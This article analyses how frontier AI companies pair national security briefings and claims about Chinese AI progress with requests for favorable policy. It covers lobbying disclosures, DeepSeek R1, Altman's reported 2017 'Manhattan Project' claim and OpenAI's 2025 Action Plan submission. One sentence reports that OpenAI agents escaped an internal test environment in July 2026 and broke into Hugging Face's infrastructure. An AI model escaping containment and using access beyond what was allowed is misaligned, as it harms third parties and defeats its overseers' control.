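# How frontier AI companies use national security briefings to seek favorable policy

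## How AI companies report to governments about their models and about China

In March 2025, OpenAI offered to keep the US federal government informed about its technology through a voluntary partnership, and asked in return for relief from state AI laws. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, regularly tell governments what their models can do, what they expect the next ones to do, and how close their Chinese competitors are. The same document or meeting often includes a request for lighter regulation, more electricity, public money, or limits on a rival. Officials want the information and often have no other way to get it, but the company supplying it has a large stake in how they respond.

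Briefings range from letters published online to classified meetings. The threat claim is the part of a briefing that describes what a rival state or its companies can do or will soon be able to do. Most documented cases come from the United States.

### The channels, and what outsiders can see of them

Public submissions are the easiest to study. When a US agency is preparing a rule or a plan, it publishes a notice, anyone may respond, and the agency usually posts the replies. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for ideas for the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy released that July. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, compared the replies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a range of think tanks and trade groups, and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them. Because the replies were public,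 readers could compare OpenAI's account of China with those of its competitors and critics.

Even this record is incomplete. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 40 federal consultations on AI and had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not made public. They kept 2,664 substantial comments and counted the sources each one cited. At equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The researchers conclude that public comments alone are probably not how industry overwhelms regulators with technical information. But they measured evidence by counting citations, and a company whose best evidence is an unreleased model has nothing to cite and may prefer to make its case in person.

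Letters and memos to congressional committees are harder to obtain than those to executive agencies because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress. The public sees them only if the company or committee releases them or someone leaks them. The Act does cover letters to agencies, though agencies can withhold trade secrets and classified material.

Testimony at an open hearing leaves a much better record, including a written statement, a video, usually a transcript, and answers to questions from members who may be hostile to the witness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lying to a committee can be a crime, which makes testimony somewhat more credible. But each senator gets only a few minutes and can't inspect the company's servers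 to check an answer.

The public usually learns little more about closed meetings between AI companies and officials than that they will happen and their broad subject. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government their models for a cybersecurity evaluation of up to 30 days before release. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence in government, OpenAI collaborated with the White House on the order, and a spokesperson later confirmed that Altman would meet administration officials and lawmakers of both parties to discuss AI.

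Classified sessions are even harder for outsiders to assess. Participants are not allowed to repeat the classified content, and independent experts who could spot weak claims are usually absent. When a reporter hears about a session, readers get someone's memory of what a company said, without the slides or supporting data.

### What lobbying disclosure does and does not reveal

The main public evidence of private meetings is the quarterly report that companies file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a fairly detailed one for April to June. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) names seven lobbyists and lists the subjects they raised, including export controls (here, mainly limits on selling AI chips abroad) and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one). The report also lists bills, including the AI OVERWATCH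 Act, the Chip Security Act and the year's defense and intelligence authorization bills, and says that the lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

Nothing there names an official, dates a meeting, gives the company's position on a bill, or describes what the lobbyists said about China or Claude. OpenAI has disclosed less. For the last quarter of 2025, it described its lobbying on computer-industry issues in one line of the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), which listed artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright. Its later filings are more specific. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), citing The Verge, lists cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and antitrust protection for information sharing among OpenAI's lobbying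 topics for July to September 2026.

The law also exempts much of what a briefing can include. Its definition of a lobbying contact excludes testimony, replies to a published call for comments, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. A company could therefore send a committee a long written account of Chinese progress, at the committee's request, without having to disclose it. The definition also excludes communications that a company could not report without revealing something the law forbids it to reveal, including classified material. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can meet with senators without being named in the filing.

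The filings do disclose how much companies spend on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. For the same quarter, Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for the chipmaker Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, which Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) described as records for both companies at the time.

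*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the three figures above add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. That is a good reason not to compare Nvidia closely with the others, but it doesn't explain how the same three filings could produce two different totals.

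Lobbying spending does not show how much national security briefing these companies do, because the same lobbyists also work on children's online safety, copyright and data-centre electricity bills. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a declared expense does not prove a favorable decision, and that a bill's presence in a filing does not show which side the company is on. The spending does show that these companies now have a standing presence in Washington. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than 226000 per day* (2026), from a group that campaigns against money in politics, counts 324 lobbyists working in the second quarter for six companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

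### Why companies know things that governments do not

A frontier developer finishes training a model weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. In that time its staff run tests, see the failures, and learn roughly what the next model will be able to do. A government that waits for the public release learns this late, which is a problem for some abilities. If a model can find security holes in widely used software, the people defending power grids and banks want to know before attackers have the same tool. This is the reasoning behind the 30-day evaluation period in the June 2026 order.

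Companies also see how people misuse their models. When someone uses a chatbot to write malware or propaganda, the conversation is stored on the company's servers, and a government sees it only if the company hands it over, willingly or under a legal order. In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, said it had closed accounts linked to state-backed hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Accidents also happen inside these companies. In July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped the controlled environment of an internal test and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an Infobae report based on OpenAI's own admission.

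An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the US government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. After that, companies could choose whether to share this information and could ask for something in return.

OpenAI knows more than the CIA about OpenAI's next model, but it has no comparable view of what the Chinese leadership intends, how many chips a Chinese laboratory has, or what that laboratory has not yet released. On those subjects, a company relies mostly on published papers, public models and what it can infer from traffic on its own service, and the intelligence agencies may well know more. A single briefing can cover both the company's own models and the threat from China, and officials can easily give its claims about China the trust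 it has earned on its own models.

### DeepSeek R1

On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly every later briefing on China would refer to. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had shown the first well-known model of this type, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it correctly solved problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, and came close to o1 in competitive programming. DeepSeek also made R1 open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it, and charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price for using it online.

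The most widely repeated number was the cost, about $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated it in a December 2024 technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek put at $294,000 in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. Much of the coverage wrongly treated $5.6 million as the cost of building DeepSeek's capability from nothing.

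Reports about DeepSeek's chips were similarly confusing. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. Washington barred sales of the H800 to China a year later. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 of the more powerful H100s, which it could not admit to because of the export controls. He produced no documents. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several types, some of which were legal to sell to China when they were bought. These figures do not contradict each other, since a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one training run, but they support very different conclusions about whether export controls were working.

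On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, wiping out close to $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss of value by any company in American history. Investors feared that if good models were this cheap, the world would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry the same day, and added that cheaper methods could be a good thing. Within two weeks, members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and the leaders of the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party had asked the White House to consider tighter chip controls. OSTP also issued its request for comments on the AI Action Plan during those two weeks.

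The commenters used DeepSeek to make different arguments. Just Security reports that OpenAI cited it as evidence of a fast-closing gap. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, pointed to DeepSeek's popularity with African developers as a reason to leave American open-weight models unrestricted, and complained that export controls hurt US firms without slowing China much. Anthropic wanted an end to chip smuggling to China.

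### The race narrative

Most of these arguments rely on the race narrative, the idea that the United States and China are competing for one decisive lead in AI and that whoever comes second loses. This narrative combines three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

One claim companies make to governments is that China is close behind. This is the easiest claim to test, since anyone can run an open-weight Chinese model on the same problems as its American competitors. DeepSeek's R1 was evidence for it, but only showed how close China was to the models the public could use. OpenAI had already announced results for o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 came out. An American company's lead depends partly on models it has not released, and the main source of information about those is the company itself.

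Another assumption is that China is pursuing the same goal, which in the strong version means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. A good model from a private company in Hangzhou does not establish what the Chinese state is aiming for. A government might care more about putting ordinary AI into factories or selling it abroad. Several of the 2025 submissions describe a contest for foreign customers, over whose open models developing countries will adopt, and that kind of contest has no set end point.

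The last claim is that whichever country falls behind will never catch up. This claim matters most to the argument, because it makes delay look intolerable and safety rules look like help for China. OpenAI, for example, warned in its submission of an irreparable Chinese advantage if American companies lost access to training data. R1 casts doubt on the claim. If a Chinese company could roughly match o1 within months of its first appearance, then leads in AI wear off quickly, and a country that is behind may soon catch up. People who believe in a permanent lead reply that past leads wore off because models could not yet do AI research themselves, and that the first country whose models can will pull away faster than anyone can copy it. They may be right, but this is a forecast about how AI will develop, and information about Chinese laboratories cannot confirm it.

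With any particular briefing, five questions help to keep these things apart:

1. What did the company claim?
2. On what evidence?
3. Who could check it?
4. What did the company request?
5. What followed?

The third question has a different answer for each channel. Anyone can challenge a public submission, but only people with clearance can challenge a claim made in a classified session. The fourth matters because a company can describe a real threat and still request a policy that would do nothing about it. The fifth is the hardest to answer well. A government may adopt a policy that a company requested because the company asked, or because officials already wanted it, and the two cases look the same from outside. An agency may also discuss a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public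 comments came with no change to the binding text.

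## The reported 2017 claim of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AI

The earliest reported case dates from 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that Sam Altman, then OpenAI's co-chairman, began telling US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. He told them that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When the officials pressed him for a source, he answered, "I've heard things."

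One official looked into the claim and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Landymore's summary of the article for the news site Futurism. Landymore also writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up, but the quoted words don't go that far, since Altman could have believed a rumor and still used it as a sales pitch. An official who looked for a Chinese project and found none would have good reason to reject the claim, but still wouldn't know what Altman had heard or whether he believed it.

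The size of the request fits the worries OpenAI's leaders had about funding at the time. In March 2024, responding to a lawsuit from its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI wrote that its leaders had realized in 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, mainly for computing power. In 2017 it spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing, roughly a quarter of its expenses. OpenAI relied on donations and had no obvious way to raise hundreds of times as much, and the federal government was one of the few institutions that could have paid.

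Altman had used the phrase "Manhattan Project" before. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz recalls a May 2015 email in which Altman, then concerned about Google as a rival, told Musk that AI needed a Manhattan Project. Marantz hears the same comparison throughout Altman's rhetoric, with Google as the enemy in business settings and China in national security ones. Altman may therefore have been using a favorite comparison to describe a large Chinese effort, and officials may have taken it as a report of a specific program. Even if so, it was careless to say this to intelligence officials, who would reasonably take "Manhattan Project" to mean a secret, state-run crash program.

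### How strong the evidence is

Farrow and Marantz worked on the article for about 18 months, interviewed more than 100 people and spoke with Altman more than a dozen times. They also reviewed hundreds of pages of internal memos and other documents. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow says he spent many hours on the phone with Altman before publication and left out some material after hearing his objections. He and Marantz also looked into lurid rumors about Altman's private life, found no evidence for them, and reported that his rivals were spreading them, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to damage him.

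This is a good reason to trust the article in general, but weaker support for any one episode in it. No minutes, slides or emails from the 2017 meetings are public. Landymore names neither the official nor the agency. Outsiders have an account of private conversations, published nine years later, with a few quoted words from each side. They can't tell whether Altman described the Chinese project in any detail, or whether "billions" was a formal proposal or a remark about what the work would cost.

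Landymore also gives no reply from Altman or OpenAI to this claim, and the 2017 meetings don't come up in the WNYC interview. The lack of a reply doesn't mean Altman accepts the claim, since he may well have answered the authors on this point during their many conversations.

Farrow told WNYC that he did not come away thinking of Altman as a villain, and that Altman often believes what he is saying when he says it. If that is right, Altman may have believed the claim, and officials would have learned little by judging his sincerity. They needed to know where his information came from, but he had no source to give when they asked.

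### What China had announced by then

China did have a large national AI policy in 2017, and anyone could read it. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and American researchers had translated the full text into English within two weeks. The State Council set goals for three dates:

| Date | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
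|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies and uses leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and use, and become its main center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

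The sums in yuan are targets for the size of an industry, not a research budget, and most of the money was supposed to come from company sales. An American official who read "1 trillion yuan" (about $150 billion at the time) as the amount Beijing meant to spend on building an AI would have badly misunderstood the plan.

China's 2017 AI plan was very different from the original Manhattan Project. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret from 1942, spent about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, all to build an atomic bomb. China's plan spread the work over ministries, provinces, universities and private companies, and covered farming, courts, hospitals, factories and schools. In November 2017 the science ministry gave leading roles to four companies: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. A country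 could succeed at all four of these specific applications without getting close to a machine that can do every kind of intellectual task.

The plan alone is not enough to dismiss Altman's claim. It included military uses of AI, such as support for command decisions, and research on brain-inspired computing, which some scientists see as a route to more general systems. A government with a public industrial plan can also have a secret program. The plan shows that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but not whether it had a crash program for AGI.

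The plan may explain what Altman had heard. In May 2017, two months before the plan's release, Paul Mozur and John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* that China was preparing a new multibillion-dollar AI initiative, citing two professors who had advised the government on it. As people in Silicon Valley repeated the news, they could easily have exaggerated it into a claim about a Manhattan Project. This is a guess, and no public evidence connects Altman to the report.

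In 2017, published sources offered enough material to alarm Washington about China. That November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned a Washington conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He took the dates from the State Council's plan and treated its goals as a forecast, which is a weak argument. He also had a stake in how Washington responded. But his audience could check his claims against the plan, while the officials who met Altman had no similar document to consult.

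### The "countries plan"

Farrow and Marantz also reported on discussions inside OpenAI in 2017 about how to deal with governments. Page Hedley, the company's ethics and policy adviser, presented ways to avoid an international arms race over AI. People at the company discussed the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as one model. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, reportedly suggested instead that OpenAI could play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war for its technology. Hedley summed up Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?"

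Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea to the magazine as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each government would do better to pay OpenAI whatever the others did, because refusing would risk falling behind one that paid. But if they all paid, none would gain an advantage over the others, and they would all have been better off if nobody had paid. Clark added that the scheme "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

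According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, the magazine reviewed documents from the time and found that the idea was popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said that people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations.

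Marantz gave more of the company's side on the podcast Offline. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), he says nearly everyone involved agrees that some version of the plan existed, but they remember it differently. Brockman denies that OpenAI was ever going to auction its technology to hostile powers, and describes a more collaborative effort. Marantz was told of one version in which several countries would have received equally powerful AI so that none dared attack another. He also says people at OpenAI apparently pitched such ideas to at least one outside investor.

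The evidence for the countries plan is better than the evidence for the 2017 meetings. Two former employees describe the plan on the record, the reporters saw documents, and OpenAI accepts that some discussion took place. The main dispute is over what the executives intended. Clark's account warrants some caution because he now works for Anthropic, a direct competitor. But Hedley's account and the documents support it, and Marantz says that he and Farrow looked especially hard at stories that might have come from rivals trying to hurt OpenAI.

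The countries plan does not prove that Altman invented the Chinese project. The plan concerned what OpenAI might offer to several governments, while Altman's reported claim concerned what one of them was already doing. But both involve the same incentive: a laboratory that needs billions of dollars gains if each government fears that another will develop advanced AI first, whether or not the fear is justified. People at OpenAI evidently understood this in 2017, and some objected strongly to making use of it.

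### What officials could check, and what followed

Altman's reported claim that China had started a crash AI program by 2017 was unusually easy to test for a threat claim. Such a program would have had staff, buildings and equipment that intelligence agencies could look for. Many later claims about China concern how far behind its laboratories are or what will happen in a few years, and reasonable people can disagree about those after seeing the same evidence.

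Large secret projects tend to leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A Chinese AGI program in 2017 would have needed some of the country's best AI researchers, most of whom published constantly and went to the same conferences as their American colleagues. It would also have needed many advanced chips, most likely from Nvidia. China could still have hidden such a program, so the official's conclusion is strong evidence against the claim but not proof. No evidence of a 2017 program has become public since, though that doesn't settle whether China is pursuing AGI today.

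There is no public sign that the government gave OpenAI the billions that Altman reportedly wanted. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 to take private investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The government did increase its own spending on AI in those years. In September 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced more than $2 billion for AI over several years, spread across many research programs.

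Officials asked for a source, got a poor answer, looked into the matter and did not provide the money. But the check may not have affected the decision, because they probably would have turned Altman down anyway. Congress would have had to approve billions of dollars for a young non-profit that had never sold a product, and whose best-known achievement of 2017 was a program that beat professional players at a simplified form of the video game Dota 2. Checking a claim would matter much more for a request that requires little government spending, such as relief from a regulation, because officials can grant that without first convincing themselves that the threat is real.

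If the account is accurate, Altman was combining an unsupported claim about China with a request for public money more than five years before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. The account can't show how often this happens or how often it works. The public learned of these meetings because an official who doubted Altman's claim described them to reporters. Officials who believe a company's claim have much less reason to tell a journalist about it, so the public is less likely to hear about unsupported claims that succeed.

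## OpenAI's March 2025 submission after DeepSeek R1

On 13 March 2025, about seven weeks after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI sent the White House science office its proposals for the AI Action Plan. The 15-page document is public, unlike the reported 2017 conversations about a Chinese Manhattan Project. OpenAI stated on the first page that it contained no confidential information. Outsiders can therefore check most of the company's claims about China and see which requests it attached to each.

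### The threat claim

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, opened by warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He gave no source for the date, which matches the goal in China's 2017 plan. Citing R1, he wrote that America was still ahead but that DeepSeek showed its lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

Lehane called R1's reasoning impressive but "at best on par with several US models", and treated the model mainly as a gauge of the competition. Showing that the American lead was narrowing would take measurements at two dates, and he gave only one. Stanford's AI Index, published a month later, had better evidence. It compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. The American lead had shrunk from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. OpenAI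 was probably right that the lead was narrowing, at least for publicly available models.

Lehane was less careful about DeepSeek as a company, calling it state-subsidized and state-controlled without giving evidence for either. Its known funding came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder also started. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, which supports Lehane's warning that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to tamper with its models. But that requirement doesn't show that the state runs the company.

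He also wrote that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and attributed this to the party's attitude toward American intellectual property. The submission links to a test by the networking company Cisco, in which R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts. But weak safeguards are poor evidence of a developer's politics, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% of the prompts in the same test and OpenAI's own GPT-4o with 86%.

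### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI was already asking for most of these policies before DeepSeek released R1, but the Chinese model gave it a new argument for them. Lehane wrote that the proposals came from the company's Economic Blueprint, with an update on copyright. OpenAI had first published the Blueprint on 13 January, a week before R1's release.

| Request | Details | Link to China that OpenAI gave |
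|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, with liability protection for companies that join | State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Copyright | Preserve fair use for AI training, resist foreign limits on it, and open up more government data | Chinese developers will train on the same works anyway |
| Money for data centers | Government purchase commitments and guarantees, tax credits, loans and a sovereign wealth fund | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the Communist Party |
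| Faster construction | Special zones with quicker permits, and possibly a national security waiver from environmental review | Global competition for AI leadership |
| Priority for equipment | "Rated orders" for gas turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear | None given directly |
| Sales to government | Faster security approval, purchasing and facility clearances | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military |

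Lehane also proposed keeping strict controls on chip exports to China while ending the caps on how many chips friendlier countries could buy.

With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy computing power, so investors know there will be a customer. A rated order is one that a supplier must fill before its ordinary orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950. If data centers could place rated orders for transformers, hospitals and electric utilities might wait longer for theirs, a consequence Lehane didn't discuss.

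Lehane wrote that a company could wait a year or more for a facility clearance, which allows it to do classified work on its premises, and that cloud software took 12 to 18 months to pass federal security checks, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for jobs such as analyzing satellite images. He also suggested a faster approval route for AI companies. One possible criterion was owning a model ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test, which OpenAI would easily meet but a company that built its product on somebody else's model could not.

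One of Lehane's proposals, requiring AI companies to provide public universities with computing power, would have cost OpenAI money. He also said the administration had already proposed the purchase guarantees, tax credits and loans, so its adoption of any of them would be weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

Another company's testimony gives some support to the complaint about slow permits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025 that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits typically took six to nine (transcript, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Microsoft builds data centers and also wants faster permits, but the government could check Smith's figures against its own files. The wetlands permit falls under a different law from the environmental review that OpenAI wanted to waive.

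OpenAI (2025) also posted a short summary of the proposals on its website. The summary kept the references to China but left out DeepSeek, the number of state bills and the liability protection.

### From a close race to fewer rules

Lehane used much the same argument against state AI laws and against limits on training data:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI.
2. The rule burdens American companies but not Chinese ones.
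3. The government should therefore remove the rule.

This isn't enough to justify the conclusion, because nearly every American law, from the minimum wage to the tax code, burdens American companies more than Chinese ones. To single out one rule, OpenAI would also have to show that the burden is heavy enough to affect which country leads, and that losing ground to China would do more damage than the rule prevents. Lehane gave no estimate of either.

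If OpenAI is right about how AI improves, a rule that modestly raised a company's costs would barely affect its models. Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. If complying with a rule used up 10% of a company's budget, the loss would be −log₁₀(0.9), or about 0.046, on a scale where a tenfold increase adds 1. A rule that delayed a release by six months, or put a whole kind of data off limits, could do much more harm.

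### State laws

OpenAI was pointing to a real problem with state laws. A company normally trains one model and offers it everywhere, and can't easily make a different version for each state. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, warned a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that different rules in Missouri and California could force companies to train more of these expensive models, according to the hearing transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, also found the worry reasonable. He cited a count of 741 pending state AI bills by the R Street Institute, a think tank, and noted that many overlapped.

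There is also a security argument for federal rules. Judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent may require classified knowledge, which federal agencies have and state regulators mostly don't. A state would also struggle to enforce its law against DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou and had already made its model free to download.

But OpenAI exaggerated the burden when it asked for relief from "781 and counting" bills. These were proposals, and most state bills never become law. Many addressed harms from particular uses of AI, such as discrimination, and would have applied mostly to the businesses using it. Lehane specifically asked for preemption only of state rules on the security of frontier models. His one example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom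 had vetoed it the previous September. But Lehane began the same item with a broader request, for a guarantee that state laws would not undermine America's lead, which could cover almost any state law on AI.

No state had a frontier safety law in force when DeepSeek released R1 and caught up, so the gap must have closed for reasons other than state regulation. OpenAI could still argue that a country with a narrow lead has less room for mistakes. That is a sensible worry about future laws, but it depends on what they would require, which Lehane didn't discuss.

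DeepSeek is also regulated. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. These rules are largely about political content, and officials may be lenient with a company they are proud of. Even so, R1 came from a country that requires something close to the prior approval American executives warn against.

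When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it argued that the federal government should handle AI rules with national security implications. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. He pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. In June 2025, 260 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because they wanted to remain free to deal with new harms as they appeared.

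OpenAI's proposal didn't address Wiener's point about Congress. A federal law could set safety standards and override state laws, which would give companies one set of rules. Lehane instead described the federal partnership as "purely voluntary", so a company could avoid a state's safety rules without accepting any binding rules in their place. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress, so the White House could only support that part of the plan.

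### Copyright

The fair use doctrine in American copyright law lets people use protected work without permission in some circumstances. Courts consider factors such as the purpose of the new use and whether it damages the market for the original. OpenAI argued that AI training qualifies because a model learns patterns from works and doesn't reproduce them for the public. The courts had not settled the question in March 2025. Meyer noted that most of the lawsuits remained unresolved, although Thomson Reuters had won a case the month before against Ross Intelligence, a legal AI start-up.

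Lehane's most dramatic prediction was that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use. His requests were much milder. He wanted the government to oppose restrictive copyright rules abroad, check whether other countries were limiting American companies' access to data, release more of its own data, and monitor the lawsuits at home. He complained that no American statute clearly protected AI training, but he did not ask for one. Meyer nevertheless read the requests as a call for a clear copyright exemption.

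He also asked the government to weigh in on lawsuits where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk. The submission doesn't mention that OpenAI was a defendant in some of those cases, including one *The New York Times* brought in December 2023.

OpenAI had a good case that copyright restricts American companies more than Chinese ones. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in a 2024 paper on an image-reading model that they had used about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. China's 2023 rules require developers to respect intellectual property, but an American novelist would have little hope of enforcing them from abroad. If American courts banned training without permission, her books would still be in Chinese models, and she might gain little from the ban while American developers fell behind. The difference was smaller in practice, though, because American companies, including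 Meta and Anthropic, had also downloaded pirated books.

R1 is poor evidence of how much copyrighted training data matters. DeepSeek has not published a list of the works it used to train V3, the model R1 was built on. Much of R1's improvement came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which requires little text from novels or newspapers. American companies had also been training on copyrighted material all along, so losing access to it can't be why their lead shrank.

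Lehane's warning also leaves out the option of paying to license copyrighted work. By the middle of 2024, OpenAI had signed licensing deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. It could fairly reply that no company can negotiate with everyone who has written something online. It had told a committee of the British House of Lords that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. Requiring permission for every work would hurt American developers badly, especially small ones. But courts have other options. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not.

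Within days, more than 400 actors, directors, musicians and other artists, including Ben Stiller, Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, responded with a letter to the White House opposing OpenAI's and Google's copyright requests. They argued that AI companies should negotiate licenses as other industries do, and that film, television and music are also American strengths worth protecting. They said the arts industry accounted for more than 2.3 million American jobs. The artists had a financial stake too, but they were right that a claim about national strength can support either side.

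Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, suggested at the May 2025 hearing that if AI companies don't pay for knowledge, people may produce less of it, and the models will stall. He told Smith that the only tension he could see was that companies wanted to pay as little as possible. Smith answered that people should be rewarded for creating intellectual property, but that copyright protects an author's words and not the ideas in them. If Schatz is right, free access would help American models now but hurt later ones. Neither man offered evidence about how large this effect would be.

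### Information in exchange for relief

Lehane presented the federal partnership as a trade. Companies would keep the government informed about their models' risks and abilities, and federal agencies could test AI systems on their own secure premises. In return, companies would get protection from state laws, an easier path to government contracts, and confidentiality for what they shared. The Commerce Department would run the program, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested new models. Meyer reported that the Trump administration had gutted the institute with mass firings.

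The government would also give companies classified intelligence about who might attack them or misuse their models, and how. If an intelligence agency learns that Chinese spies are trying to steal a model's trained parameters, the company needs to know about it to stop them. The company may in turn have seen attempts to use its models for hacking that no agency knows about.

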